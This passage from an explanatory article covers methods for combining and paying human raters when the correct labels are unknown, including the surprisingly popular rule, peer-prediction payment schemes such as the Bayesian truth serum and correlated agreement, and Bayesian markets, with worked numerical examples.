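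The panel doesn't have to be huge. With thirty ideal raters, the rule gets the Philadelphia model wrong only about 2% of the time. Showing that it beats majority voting takes more data, because majorities are usually right. Prelec and colleagues simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 ideal raters each. The rule did significantly better than the majority in only about 40% of them, and the majority never did significantly better than the rule.

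### State capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items in four subject areas:

- State capitals: three groups of 51, 32 and 33 people, from MIT and Princeton, judged 50 statements like the one about Philadelphia, one for each state.
- Trivia: 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged 80 true-or-false statements, such as "The Iron Age comes after the Bronze Age".
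- Skin lesions: 25 dermatologists judged from photographs whether lesions were benign or malignant. Biopsies had settled the correct answer for all 80 images, of which each dermatologist saw 60.
- Art prices: 20 MIT graduate students and a group of art professionals judged whether each of 90 artworks was worth more than 30,000 dollars.

Across all 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than picking the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, though that difference was not statistically significant.

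The gains varied widely by subject. The rule made 48% fewer errors than the majority on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia. Raters' average predictions may explain the difference. The table lists the averages that Prelec and colleagues report for each subject, with the threshold calculated from them using the formula above. These thresholds are rough because they come from averages over many questions.

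| Subject | Vote counted as yes | Yes share predicted by yes voters | Yes share predicted by no voters | Implied threshold for yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State capitals | true | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| Trivia | true | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| Skin lesions | malignant | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| Art, students | above 30,000 dollars | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| Art, professionals | above 30,000 dollars | 53% | 14% | 23% |

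On trivia the implied threshold is close to 50%, so the rule seldom differs from a majority vote. Prelec and colleagues report that the average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of trivia items, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. The online workers may have put less thought into their predictions. Or people may have little idea how many others think that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique, whereas most people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can guess why others would say Philadelphia.

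On art prices, the low threshold removed the majority's bias against calling works expensive. Prelec and colleagues put this threshold at about 25%, close to the figures in the table. The resulting verdicts distinguished cheap from expensive works about as well as the best individuals in each group did.

These percentages probably overstate the benefit on ordinary questions. The capital statements all contain a misleading cue, the size of the city. Prelec and colleagues also chose the trivia so that the majority in a pilot test was wrong on about half the items. Such questions give the rule more errors to correct than a typical labelling project would.

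### 256 football games

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on future events by using it to predict the winner of each of the 256 regular-season games in the 2017–18 US National Football League season. Each week they paid 100 new people on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to pick the winners, rate their confidence and estimate how many others would agree. The main analysis used only participants who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", about 18 a week. They chose this group after looking at the results, and the rule did much worse when they included everyone.

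They first reported that the rule got 174 games right, slightly more than the 172.5 for a majority vote of the same people (ties count as half). But Marcellin Martinie, who works on related methods, alerted them to a mistake in the analysis. The *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* lowers the rule's total to 170, slightly below the majority vote. The rule still beat 69 of 94 media experts, but so did the majority vote, which doesn't require people to predict each other's answers.

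A small error in the predictions can overturn a large majority. In one game, only 22% of participants picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but participants had predicted on average that 20% would, so the rule picked the Browns. The Steelers won. Across games, the correlation between expected and actual agreement was only about 0.3, even in the most knowledgeable group.

A difference of 2.5 games in one season could easily be chance, so this result doesn't show that the rule is worse than a majority vote. It does suggest that the rule helps little when there may be no informed minority, since no fan can know who will win on Sunday the way someone can know that Harrisburg is the capital. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule finds the answer that best fits the raters' evidence, which can be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading.

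### Probabilities and estimates

Among raters who vote for the same label, the original rule can give less weight to those with better evidence. Each yes vote raises the actual share of yes votes, but the voter's prediction also raises the average predicted share, which the actual share must exceed for yes to win. An ordinary yes voter on Philadelphia predicts that 6/7 of raters will vote yes, so their net contribution to yes is 1/7. A rater with conclusive evidence for yes would predict 20/21 and contribute only 1/21, a third as much.

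*Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) avoids this with a version based on confidence. Raters report a probability instead of a vote, and predict the average probability that others will report. The organiser picks yes if the actual average is higher than the predicted one. In the Philadelphia model, the actual average is 50% and the predicted average is 57%, so the answer is still no. But a rater who is certain of yes contributes five times as much as an ordinary yes voter. Wilkening and colleagues found that the confidence-based version outperformed the original on 500 decision problems, and that people who were right more often on similar problems had more influence on the result.

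*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance is unknown* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses the same kind of report to produce a probability instead of a yes or no. It takes a weighted average of the raters' probabilities, giving more weight to raters whose own probability is further from the average they expect others to give. The theory is that people with private evidence know that they differ from the crowd. People with eccentric beliefs may also know that they differ, so the homeopathy problem remains.

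Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a similar correction in 2019 for numerical estimates, such as a price or a quantity. Suppose that everyone has seen the same public figure *s*, and that each person also has a private clue. The private clues are correct on average. People give weight *w* to their clue and 1−*w* to the public figure, so the crowd's average estimate is

$$\bar{x}=(1-w)s+w\theta,$$

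where $\theta$ is the true value. The public figure pulls the average away from the truth, however large the crowd. When people predict the others' average, they know the public figure but have to use their own estimate in place of the others' clues. The average prediction is therefore $\bar z=(1-w)s+w\bar x$, which is even closer to the public figure. Subtracting gives $\bar x-\bar z=w(\theta-\bar x)$. The gap between estimates and predictions thus points from the crowd's average towards the truth.

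If the public figure is 60, the true value is 100 and *w* is one half, the average estimate is 80 and the average prediction is 70. An organiser who doesn't know *w* can cautiously add the gap of 10 to the average estimate, which gives 90. One who knows *w* can first divide the gap by *w*, then add the resulting 20 to get 100.

Organisers who have many questions can combine raters' predictions with the reliability estimates of the previous section. In *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, McCoy (2018) builds a statistical model in which raters vote and predict with some error, and uses it to infer both the answers and each rater's expertise. McCoy also adapts the surprisingly popular rule to open-ended questions by asking raters to name the answers they expect others to give most often.

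### More than two labels

With three or more labels, several can get more votes than predicted, so being surprisingly popular no longer identifies a single answer. Prelec and colleagues therefore divide each label's share of the votes by the share to expect before anyone knows the answer, and pick the label with the highest ratio. They recover the expected share from the predictions. Let $f_k$ be the share of votes for label *k*, and let $g(i\mid k)$ be the average share that voters for *k* predict for label *i*. The score of label *k* is

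$$V(k)=f_k\sum_i\frac{g(i\mid k)}{g(k\mid i)}.$$

For ideal raters, the sum is one divided by the expected share. On the Philadelphia question, "yes" scores 0.67/0.83 = 0.8 and "no" scores 0.33/0.17 = 2, which gives the same answer as before.

This version also assumes that people who vote for a label give it a higher probability than people who vote for any other label do. The assumption fails if, for example, A's voters give A a 40% probability while B's voters give A 45% and B 55%. If A is correct, B's voters were closer to the truth than A's voters, and the formula wrongly picks B.

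### Rankings

Raters who have to put four items in order can choose from 24 possible orders. With ten items there are more than three million, so nobody could predict what share of raters will choose each one. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) ask raters a simpler question, such as which order will be most common. They then apply the formula separately to each pair of items. The formula requires percentages, which they derive from the predicted orders using two numbers fitted on questions with known answers.

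In one experiment, 720 people on Mechanical Turk ranked countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, four at a time. Their votes and their predictions about other raters were each about as accurate as random guesses, but combining them produced much better rankings. When people gave full rankings for both, the method beat all the standard voting rules it was compared with, even though those rules used three times as many votes. When people gave a full ranking for only one of the two, the method worked better if that was the prediction.

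*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) tests the surprisingly popular method on longer lists. Its 432 participants saw five items at a time out of 36. Applying the method to each group of five and then merging the results worked better than merging the votes first. Asking people only for their top two items, and for the two they expected others to choose, worked about as well as asking for full rankings.

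They also fitted a model with two kinds of raters, experts and non-experts, and estimated that fewer than 20% were experts. The experts' votes were close to the true ranking, but their predictions of others' votes were far from it. The non-experts' votes and predictions were both far from it. The experts therefore seem to have known that most people would get the ranking wrong, as the method requires.

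*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) published a combined data set of 12,384 responses from 1,152 people. The table shows how well different question formats recovered the full ranking of 50 or 36 items. A correlation of 1 means the recovered ranking matches the true one, and 0 means the two are unrelated. In both columns, items are ranked by how many others they beat in head-to-head comparisons.

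| Items shown | Vote | Prediction | Correlation, votes only | Correlation, with predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 50 | full ranking | full ranking | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 4 of 50 | top item | top item | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 5 of 36 | full ranking | full ranking | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 5 of 36 | top three | full ranking | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 5 of 36 | top two | top two | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| 5 of 36 | top item | top item | 0.11 | 0.25 |

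Predictions helped in nearly every format and with all three voting rules tested. The three exceptions all came from the rule that ranks items by their worst head-to-head result. When people named only a top item for both their vote and their prediction, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.41 to 0.38 with four items shown and from 0.40 to 0.38 with five. When they voted for a top item and predicted the top three, it stayed at 0.40.

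These gains are far larger than those on trivia. Both groups of participants came from Mechanical Turk, so that source of raters can't by itself explain the weak trivia result. One reason for caution is that the three ranking papers share authors and participants. Another is that the researchers used the true ranking to choose which items to show together, always six places apart, which an organiser who doesn't know the ranking could not do. The votes were also surprisingly poor to begin with, so a better panel would leave less room for improvement.

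### An unknown prior and dishonest predictions

The proof of the surprisingly popular rule assumes a large crowd whose votes are independent given the correct label. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information (2023)* considers a much harder case, with only two experts. Each recommends one of two actions and predicts what the other will recommend. The organiser knows nothing about the prior or the quality of the experts' evidence, and wants to limit the worst-case loss compared with someone who knows both.

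If the experts' evidence can be related in any way, predictions don't help, because no method has a better worst case than always following the first expert. If their evidence is independent given the correct answer, predictions can help considerably, at least when the organiser must use a fixed rule. When the organiser may randomise, predictions help only under further assumptions, such as two experts having equally good evidence.

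Independence matters for large crowds too. Suppose a false rumour occasionally spreads to many raters, each of whom thinks few others have heard it. When it spreads, the wrong answer gets more votes than predicted, so the rule picks it. The vote share depends on how far the rumour has spread as well as on the truth, and the predictions can't separate the two effects.

All of this assumes honest predictions. Prelec and colleagues warn that someone who wants a particular answer to win can submit a falsely low prediction for it. In the Philadelphia model, "yes" would win if just over a sixth of the raters voted yes and predicted that nobody else would. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) presents a related voting method for people who care about the outcome, in which no group can gain by misreporting together if everyone else is honest. A rater paid to label data usually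 wants to finish quickly rather than to influence the result, and the organiser can try to change that through the payment.

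## How can raters be paid for truthful reports that nobody can check?

If the organiser can learn some of the correct labels, they can mix in items with known answers, called gold questions, and pay raters for answering those correctly. Raters who can't tell which items are gold questions then do best to answer every item honestly. Lehmann considers direct comparison with the truth superior wherever it is possible, because honesty is then a rater's best strategy whatever the other raters do. Even a small chance of being checked preserves this incentive, but the stakes must be higher to compensate.

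An organiser who knows none of the labels can only compare a rater's report with other raters' reports. Payment rules that do this are called peer prediction. They aim to create an equilibrium in which everyone reports their own signal, meaning that no rater can gain by doing otherwise while the rest are honest. There are usually other equilibria, including some in which nobody looks at the items. The theory assumes that raters want to earn as much as possible on average and don't care which label the organiser ends up with.

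### Paying for agreement

The obvious rule is to pay a rater whenever their label matches a randomly chosen peer's. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game on this idea in 2004, in which two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same description. Random pairing and a list of forbidden words made it hard to collude. The game produced image labels cheaply, but Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because few partners will know the species.

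In the Philadelphia model, the same incentive removes the informed minority's answers from the data. A "no" voter expects 5/7 of the others to vote "yes". If a match pays a dollar, the "no" voter expects 71 cents from saying "yes" and 29 cents from saying "no". "Yes" voters expect 86 cents from saying "yes", so they have no reason to switch. Everyone says "yes", and the organiser gets a unanimous wrong answer instead of one with 67% support. The surprisingly popular rule can't recover the correct answer, because it needs some "no" votes.

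The harmful outputs from the first section have the same problem. A rater who notices the warning sign expects only 30% of the other raters to have noticed it, so they earn more by not reporting it.

Paying raters for agreeing with each other rewards truthful reports if every rater, whatever their signal, expects it to be the most common one among the others. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, call such signals self-dominating. According to Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, this expectation is reasonable when people observe the same thing, such as the number of customers in a restaurant at a given time. It is not reasonable for a customer who dislikes a product with an excellent reputation, because that customer may well believe that most buyers are satisfied. The condition also fails, by definition, for informed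 raters who know that they are in the minority.

Agreement payments can fail even if yes-or-no signals would satisfy the condition, because real impressions come in degrees. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) give an example in which graders form an impression of an essay on a continuous scale with an average of 0. The teacher tells them to pass essays above 0.1. A grader whose impression is 0.11 knows that some of it is probably luck, and so expects a peer's impression to be closer to average. The chance that the peer is also above 0.1 is only 48%, so the grader expects a higher payment for failing the essay. When graders near the pass mark do this, the effective mark rises, and those just above the new mark have the same reason to fail their essays, until everyone fails every essay. Only a pass mark of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, and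 any small error leads graders towards always passing or always failing.

Another version, reciprocal scoring, splits raters into groups and pays each group for how close its median report is to another group's median. Lehmann argues that this gives people more reason to share private information, since a group's median is often more accurate than any one member's report. But on a yes-or-no question the median is the majority's answer, so this method would not help the few who know that Harrisburg is the capital.

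### Scoring what a report implies

Someone who votes no on Philadelphia can't match most of the other raters, but they know that the yes share is likely to be lower than a yes voter would think. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives a peer-based payment rule that rewards this knowledge.

Their method uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays for a probability forecast in such a way that forecasters expect to earn most by stating what they really believe. One such rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. The rater never has to make a forecast, because the organiser derives one from the label:

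1. The rater reports a label.
2. The organiser uses Bayes' rule to work out what someone with that signal should expect a peer to report.
3. The organiser looks at the peer's actual label and pays the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave it.

For Philadelphia, the organiser turns a report of "no" into a forecast that the peer will say yes with probability 5/7, and a report of "yes" into a forecast of 6/7. A no voter who reports honestly expects

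$$\tfrac57\ln\tfrac57+\tfrac27\ln\tfrac27=-0.60,$$

while saying yes would bring

$$\tfrac57\ln\tfrac67+\tfrac27\ln\tfrac17=-0.67.$$

The peer will probably say yes in either case, but reporting "no" gives a more accurate forecast of that probability. A yes voter has an expected score of −0.41 for honesty and −0.47 for lying. Miller and colleagues had consumer reviews in mind, and in their example 65% of experiences with a product are good. A buyer who had a bad experience has an expected score of −0.69 for reporting it and −0.75 for hiding it.

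The organiser can eliminate negative payments by adding a constant to every payment, which doesn't change the incentives. Multiplying all payments by a larger factor makes it worthwhile for raters to look at the item properly. With at least three raters, the organiser can avoid a net cost by having raters fund one another's rewards.

If raters report in sequence and the organiser scores each against the next, the last rater has no successor and so no reason to be careful. The second-to-last rater then can't rely on the last report and also loses the incentive to be careful, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier rater, back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this by keeping the final three reports secret until all three are in, and scoring those raters in a circle.

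The information the method needs is harder to get. The organiser must know the prior and how people would vote in each case, which for Philadelphia means the whole table from the first section. Suppose the organiser wrongly thinks that yes voters expect 70% of others to say yes and that no voters expect 40%. No voters actually expect 71%, almost exactly the organiser's figure for yes voters, so they earn more by saying yes. The raters must also share the same prior. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls this assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method.

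### Paying more for rare answers

The peer truth serum of Faltings and colleagues needs less information. It pays for agreement, but pays more if the answer is rare. As Radanovic and Faltings (2018), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, write it, a match on label *x* earns an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{P(x)},$$

where *P*(*x*) is normally the share of raters one would expect to report *x* before anyone has looked at the item. A report that doesn't match earns nothing.

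The expected shares for Philadelphia are 5/6 for yes and 1/6 for no, so a match on yes pays 1.20 and a match on no pays 6. A no voter expects 2/7 × 6 = 1.71 from reporting no and 5/7 × 1.20 = 0.86 from reporting yes. A yes voter expects 1.03 from reporting yes and 0.86 from reporting no. Both expect more from reporting honestly, even though the no voter is unlikely to match.

For the payment scheme to work, a rater's signal has to raise their estimate of how many others share it by a larger factor than it raises their estimate for any other signal. Faltings and colleagues call this condition self-predicting. With two labels, positive correlation between raters' signals is enough, so an informed minority can easily satisfy the condition.

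The organiser still needs a reasonable value for *P*. If the organiser assumes 50:50, the rule only pays for agreement. In the Philadelphia model, the assumed share of yes votes must lie between 5/7 (71%), which no voters expect, and 6/7 (86%), which yes voters expect. Below that range the no voters switch to yes, and above it the yes voters switch to no. Faltings and colleagues suggest publishing a running tally of past reports, which new raters would adopt as their prior. This suits a stream of reports about one thing, such as air pollution in a city or a product's rating, better than a labelling project in which each item gets five votes.

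Radanovic and Faltings cite their earlier proof that if raters give only a label on a single item, no payment rule can make honesty an equilibrium for every set of beliefs that raters might share. An organiser who doesn't know the raters' beliefs must therefore either ask for more than a label or use more than one item.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each rater for a label and a prediction of how other raters will answer. The surprisingly popular rule later used the same two questions. Raters must still have a common prior, but the organiser doesn't have to know it.

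Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, gives the payment as the sum of two scores. Let $\bar x_k$ be the actual share of raters who chose answer *k*, and let $\bar y_k$ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for *k*. A rater who chooses *k* and predicts shares $y_1,\dots,y_m$ for the *m* possible answers earns

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}.$$

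The information score is positive if the answer is more common than raters predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. It is a version of the logarithmic scoring rule, so raters do best to predict the share of raters they expect to give each answer. In a large crowd, one rater's reports hardly affect the averages, so raters can't improve their information score by distorting their prediction.

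In the Philadelphia model, yes voters predict 6/7 for yes and no voters predict 5/7. Since two thirds of raters vote yes, the geometric means of the predictions are

$$\bar y_{\text{yes}}=\left(\tfrac67\right)^{2/3}\left(\tfrac57\right)^{1/3}=0.807,\qquad \bar y_{\text{no}}=\left(\tfrac17\right)^{2/3}\left(\tfrac27\right)^{1/3}=0.180.$$

The information score for yes is ln(0.667/0.807) = −0.19, and the score for no is ln(0.333/0.180) = +0.62.

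Raters don't know whether Philadelphia is the capital when they answer, so they can't choose an answer from these two scores alone. If it were the capital, 20/21 of raters would vote yes, and the same calculation would give +0.11 for yes and −1.13 for no. Yes voters think there is a 2/3 chance that it is the capital, and no voters think there is a 1/6 chance. Weighting the two cases by these probabilities gives the expected scores in the last two rows.

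| Information score | for answering yes | for answering no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If Philadelphia is the capital | +0.11 | −1.13 |
| If Philadelphia is not the capital | −0.19 | +0.62 |
| Expected by a yes voter | +0.01 | −0.55 |
| Expected by a no voter | −0.14 | +0.32 |

Each group expects to earn the most by answering honestly. People who vote yes are wrong about the capital and will lose money, but they don't know that.

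People treat their own signal as evidence about everyone else's. A no voter thinks 29% of raters will vote no and knows that yes voters predict only 14%, so they expect "no" to be more common than the average prediction. Yes voters have the same reason to expect this of "yes". In Prelec's survey data, 33% of respondents correctly voted no on the Philadelphia question, while they predicted on average that 23% would.

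### Three raters

The Bayesian truth serum's guarantee holds for an infinite crowd and for some large finite ones, but the necessary size depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three raters in which lying pays more than honesty. Each rater gets a high or low signal. There is a 70% chance that all three raters have an 80% chance of a high signal, and a 30% chance that they all have a 10% chance. A rater with a high signal expects a payment of −0.45 for reporting honestly and +0.30 for claiming a low signal.

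This happens because the formula leaves out the rater in question and one other when it measures the actual share of high reports, so with three raters only one report remains. After a correction to avoid shares of zero, the measured share can only be one third or two thirds. Raters with a high signal predict that 76% of reports will be high, so a high report looks less common than predicted even when every rater gives one.

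Witkowski and Parkes' robust version works for any group of three or more, as long as there are only two possible answers. It asks for the same two reports and scores each rater with the help of two others, here called the reference and the peer:

1. Take the reference's prediction of the yes share.
2. If the rater voted yes, move this prediction up. If the rater voted no, move it down by the same amount. The amount is the distance from the prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.
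3. Treat the result as a forecast of the peer's vote and score it with a quadratic rule, under which a forecast's expected score falls with its squared distance from the true probability.
4. Score the rater's own prediction against the peer's vote in the same way and add the two scores.

Suppose a no voter on Philadelphia has a reference who voted yes and predicts 86%. A vote of no moves this to 71%, and a vote of yes moves it to 100%. If the no voter knew both signals, they would put the probability that the peer votes yes at 73%, so the honest vote gives a much better forecast. The honest vote always gives the better forecast because the rater's own signal is evidence that the reference didn't have, and it moves the best forecast to one side of the reference's prediction. Of two forecasts equally far from that prediction, the one on the same side as the best forecast must be closer to it.

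The robust version also never pays a negative amount. The original can impose an unlimited loss on someone who predicts 0% or 100%.

### Comparing different items

Organisers who have many items don't need to ask for predictions. They can find out how common each answer is by looking at raters' reports on other items. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed such a rule for two labels in 2013. It pays for agreement on the same item and subtracts agreement between reports on different items. A simple way to calculate it, which Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, use for hospitals that sell labels for medical images, averages over all *N* items:

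$$\frac1N\sum_i \mathbf 1[a_i=b_i]\;-\;\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbf 1[a_i=b_j].$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the labels that two raters give to item *i*, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the labels match and 0 if not.

Suppose two hospitals label the same four images. The first reports malignant, benign, benign, benign, and the second reports malignant, benign, benign, malignant. They agree on three of the four images. There are also twelve ways to pair the first hospital's label for one image with the second's label for a different image, and the labels match in five of them. The first hospital's score is the rate of agreement on the same image minus the rate on different images, or 3/4 − 5/12 = 1/3. If it had called all four images benign, it would have matched on two of the four images and six of the twelve pairs, for a score of zero. A rater who always gives the same answer matches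 a peer equally often whether or not they are looking at the same item, so the two rates cancel.

In the harmful outputs example, honest raters say "unsafe" if they notice the warning sign and "safe" if they don't. If all raters are honest, 23% of reports are "unsafe". The table compares an honest rater with one who always says "safe", when the other raters are honest.

| | Agreement on the same output | Agreement on different outputs | Difference |
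| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest rater | 68.0% | 64.6% | 3.4% |
| Always "safe" | 77.0% | 77.0% | 0 |

The lazy rater would earn more than the honest one under a plain agreement payment, but earns nothing under the new rule. The honest rater's advantage is still small because harmful outputs are rare. If a rater values the effort of reading an output at ten cents, the organiser has to stake about three dollars on each output to make reading worthwhile, compared with 56 cents if half the outputs were harmful.

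With more than two labels, subtracting chance agreement does not always make truthful reports pay best. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of essays graded from one to five. When one evaluator thinks an essay deserves a one, a peer may well think it deserves a two. If both report a one in either case, they match more often and earn more than they would by reporting truthfully. The rule prevents this only if each grade an evaluator has in mind makes every other grade less likely than usual for a peer. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition on 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, covering 104 grading questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

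Their correlated agreement rule therefore changes what counts as a match. For each pair of labels, let

$$\Delta_{ij}=P(i,j)-P(i)P(j),$$

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that two honest raters give *i* and *j* to the same item. Labels *i* and *j* count as a match if $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive, which means that they occur together more often than chance. A one and a two would then match without anyone having to misreport. As before, the rater's pay is matches on the same item minus matches across items.

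When everyone is honest, the expected payment is the sum of all the positive $\Delta_{ij}$. Other strategies only change which entries are summed, and leaving out positive entries or including negative ones can't increase the total. If a rater's answers don't depend on the items, the sum is made up of whole rows of the table. Each row adds up to zero, so the expected payment is zero.

Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness. No combination of strategies has a higher expected payment than everyone reporting honestly, and the expected payment is strictly lower if any rater answers without looking. Some informed strategies can still tie with honesty. For example, a rater who can tell apes from monkeys can call them all monkeys without losing pay if the two labels match each other and the same other labels. Strong truthfulness, a stricter property, allows ties only when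 all raters swap the labels in the same way. Correlated agreement roughly achieves this on about half of the 104 questions. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no rule of this type can do better if it uses only information about which labels are positively correlated.

Two raters and three items are enough in principle, but the rule has several requirements:

- The items must be alike beforehand, so that nothing distinguishes them except what a rater learns by examining them. If raters flag medical questions more often than others, someone could earn money by flagging every medical question unread.
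- Raters see the items in random order and don't know which reports the organiser will compare.
- The organiser knows which pairs of labels are positively correlated, or has enough items to estimate this from the reports.

Frongillo and colleagues found that graded impressions are a problem here too, though a smaller one than with plain agreement payments. Raters no longer drift towards giving everything the same label. But in many cases they will stick to only one dividing line between "safe" and "unsafe", and that line depends on how their impressions are distributed, not on the organiser's instructions. The robust truth serum has the same limitation. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for a finer scale, such as low, medium and high, paying with correlated agreement, and letting the organiser decide which grades count as unsafe.

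### Bonuses and letter grades

All of these rules make honesty the best choice on average, which is enough only if raters value each extra point equally. Many employers instead pay a bonus to workers whose score passes a threshold, and students who grade one another's essays care more about getting an A than about their exact score.

Zhang and colleagues show how paying a bonus only above a score threshold can backfire with the peer truth serum. On a question like the Philadelphia one, a match on "no" earns 6 points and a match on "yes" earns 1.2. Honest raters average 1.14 points, and raters who always say "no" average 1. But honest raters earn the full 6 points only 5% of the time, while raters who always say "no" earn them 17% of the time. If the bonus requires more than 2 points on a single question, raters have a better chance of getting it by saying "no" regardless of their signal.

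A standard remedy is to pay raters by lottery, with a higher score giving a better chance of winning one fixed prize. Every rater who wants the prize then wants the highest average score. But the lottery adds noise, which makes careful raters less certain of earning more than careless ones. Zhang and colleagues remove some of this noise by dividing the items into batches and running a separate lottery for each. For two labels, they also propose a new rule that fixes in advance how often each label should occur. If a rater uses one label too often, the organiser randomly flips some of those reports before counting agreements, so raters gain nothing from overusing the popular answer.

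### Truthful reports and a wrong majority

Even if the payments work perfectly and every rater reports their signal, two thirds of the raters in the Philadelphia model still say yes, because that is what their signals indicate. Goel, Reeves and Pennock, who designed a payment method called collective revelation, list truthful reporting and adjusting for better-informed experts as separate features a method can have. The payment can only keep the minority's reports in the data, and the organiser needs an aggregation rule to make use of them.

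The information the organiser uses to pay raters often helps identify the correct answer too. Miller and colleagues' method requires a table of vote shares, which is enough to work out the answer from the vote count. The peer truth serum requires the expected share of yes votes, here 83%, and the actual share is lower, which points to no. With correlated agreement, the organiser can compare reports on one item with reports on the others. If raters flag 23% of outputs on average but 80% of them flag this one, it is probably harmful, although the organiser would need the base rate of harmful outputs to calculate how likely that is.

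The Bayesian truth serum collects everything that the surprisingly popular rule requires, and the organiser can also use its scores to identify the better-informed raters. Prelec proves that, when everyone is honest, a rater's total score equals the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual state of the world, plus a constant that is the same for everybody. In the Philadelphia model, raters who vote "no" score +0.61 in total and those who vote "yes" score −0.31. The gap of 0.92 is the logarithm of the ratio of 5/6 to 1/3, the probabilities that the two groups gave to the truth. The organiser can therefore choose the answer whose supporters scored higher.

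That proof assumes the common prior. In the earlier example, the 10% of raters who believe that homeopathy cures cancer would receive an information score of about +1.1. They reported their opinion truthfully, as the payment was meant to ensure, but a high score doesn't show that the opinion is correct.

High earnings under a rule that compares different items can mislead in the same way. Take the earlier panel of 30 informed raters and 70 who follow a cue that is right on 60% of items, and assume both labels are equally common. When everyone reports what they see, a cue-follower agrees with a random peer on 88% of items and an informed rater on 72%. After subtracting the 50% agreement expected by chance, the cue-follower earns 0.38 per item and the informed rater 0.22. An organiser who treated earnings as a sign of reliability would therefore give more weight to the cue-followers than to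 the informed raters.

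## Can bets on other raters' answers show whom to trust?

When people bet on an event whose outcome everyone will eventually learn, those who know something tend to make money. In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell an asset that pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The informed traders can be a small minority. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* summarises an April 2026 study of 1.72 million accounts on the betting platform Polymarket, in which market makers and skilled traders held about 3% of accounts and made more than 30% of the profits. According to The Jerusalem Post, roughly 3% of traders also accounted for most of the price movement in response to new information, while 67% of accounts belonged to people who lost money through bad luck or lack of skill.

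An organiser who will never learn the correct label can still settle bets on how the other raters answer, though not bets on the label itself.

### Baillon's Bayesian market

Baillon (2017), in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, proposes an asset that pays a dollar multiplied by the share of raters who answer yes to a question. The market works as follows:

1. Each rater answers yes or no.
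2. The organiser draws a price at random between zero and one dollar.
3. Raters who answered yes may buy the asset from the organiser at that price, and raters who answered no may sell it to the organiser.
4. The organiser goes through with one side's trades only if most raters on the other side also want to trade.
5. Buyers earn the actual share of yes answers minus the price. Sellers earn the price minus the share.

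In the Philadelphia model, raters who vote yes expect 6/7 of raters to say yes, so they will pay up to 86 cents. Those who vote no expect 5/7 to say yes, so they will sell for 71 cents or more. Both sides want to trade at any price between the two.

A no voter gains nothing by claiming to be a yes voter. The claim would let them buy the asset, but they value it at only 71 cents, and the other no voters won't sell below that price, so no trade takes place. Answering honestly is therefore an equilibrium. The organiser doesn't have to ask for predictions, because whether a rater is a buyer or a seller already shows whether they expect a high or a low share.

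But the incentive is small. The random price falls between 71 and 86 cents only one time in seven, and an honest rater expects to earn about one cent per question. Someone who votes yes without thinking expects 0.7 cents. If thinking about a question takes ten cents' worth of a rater's time, the asset would have to pay up to about 32 dollars instead of one to make that worthwhile.

Raters can't trade directly with each other, because a yes voter looking to buy and a no voter willing to sell would learn each other's signals. With a common prior and the same two signals, they would reach the same estimate and have nothing to bet on. The organiser prevents this by acting as an intermediary. In Baillon's basic model, everyone knows from the start that both kinds of signal are present, so they learn nothing new from a completed trade.

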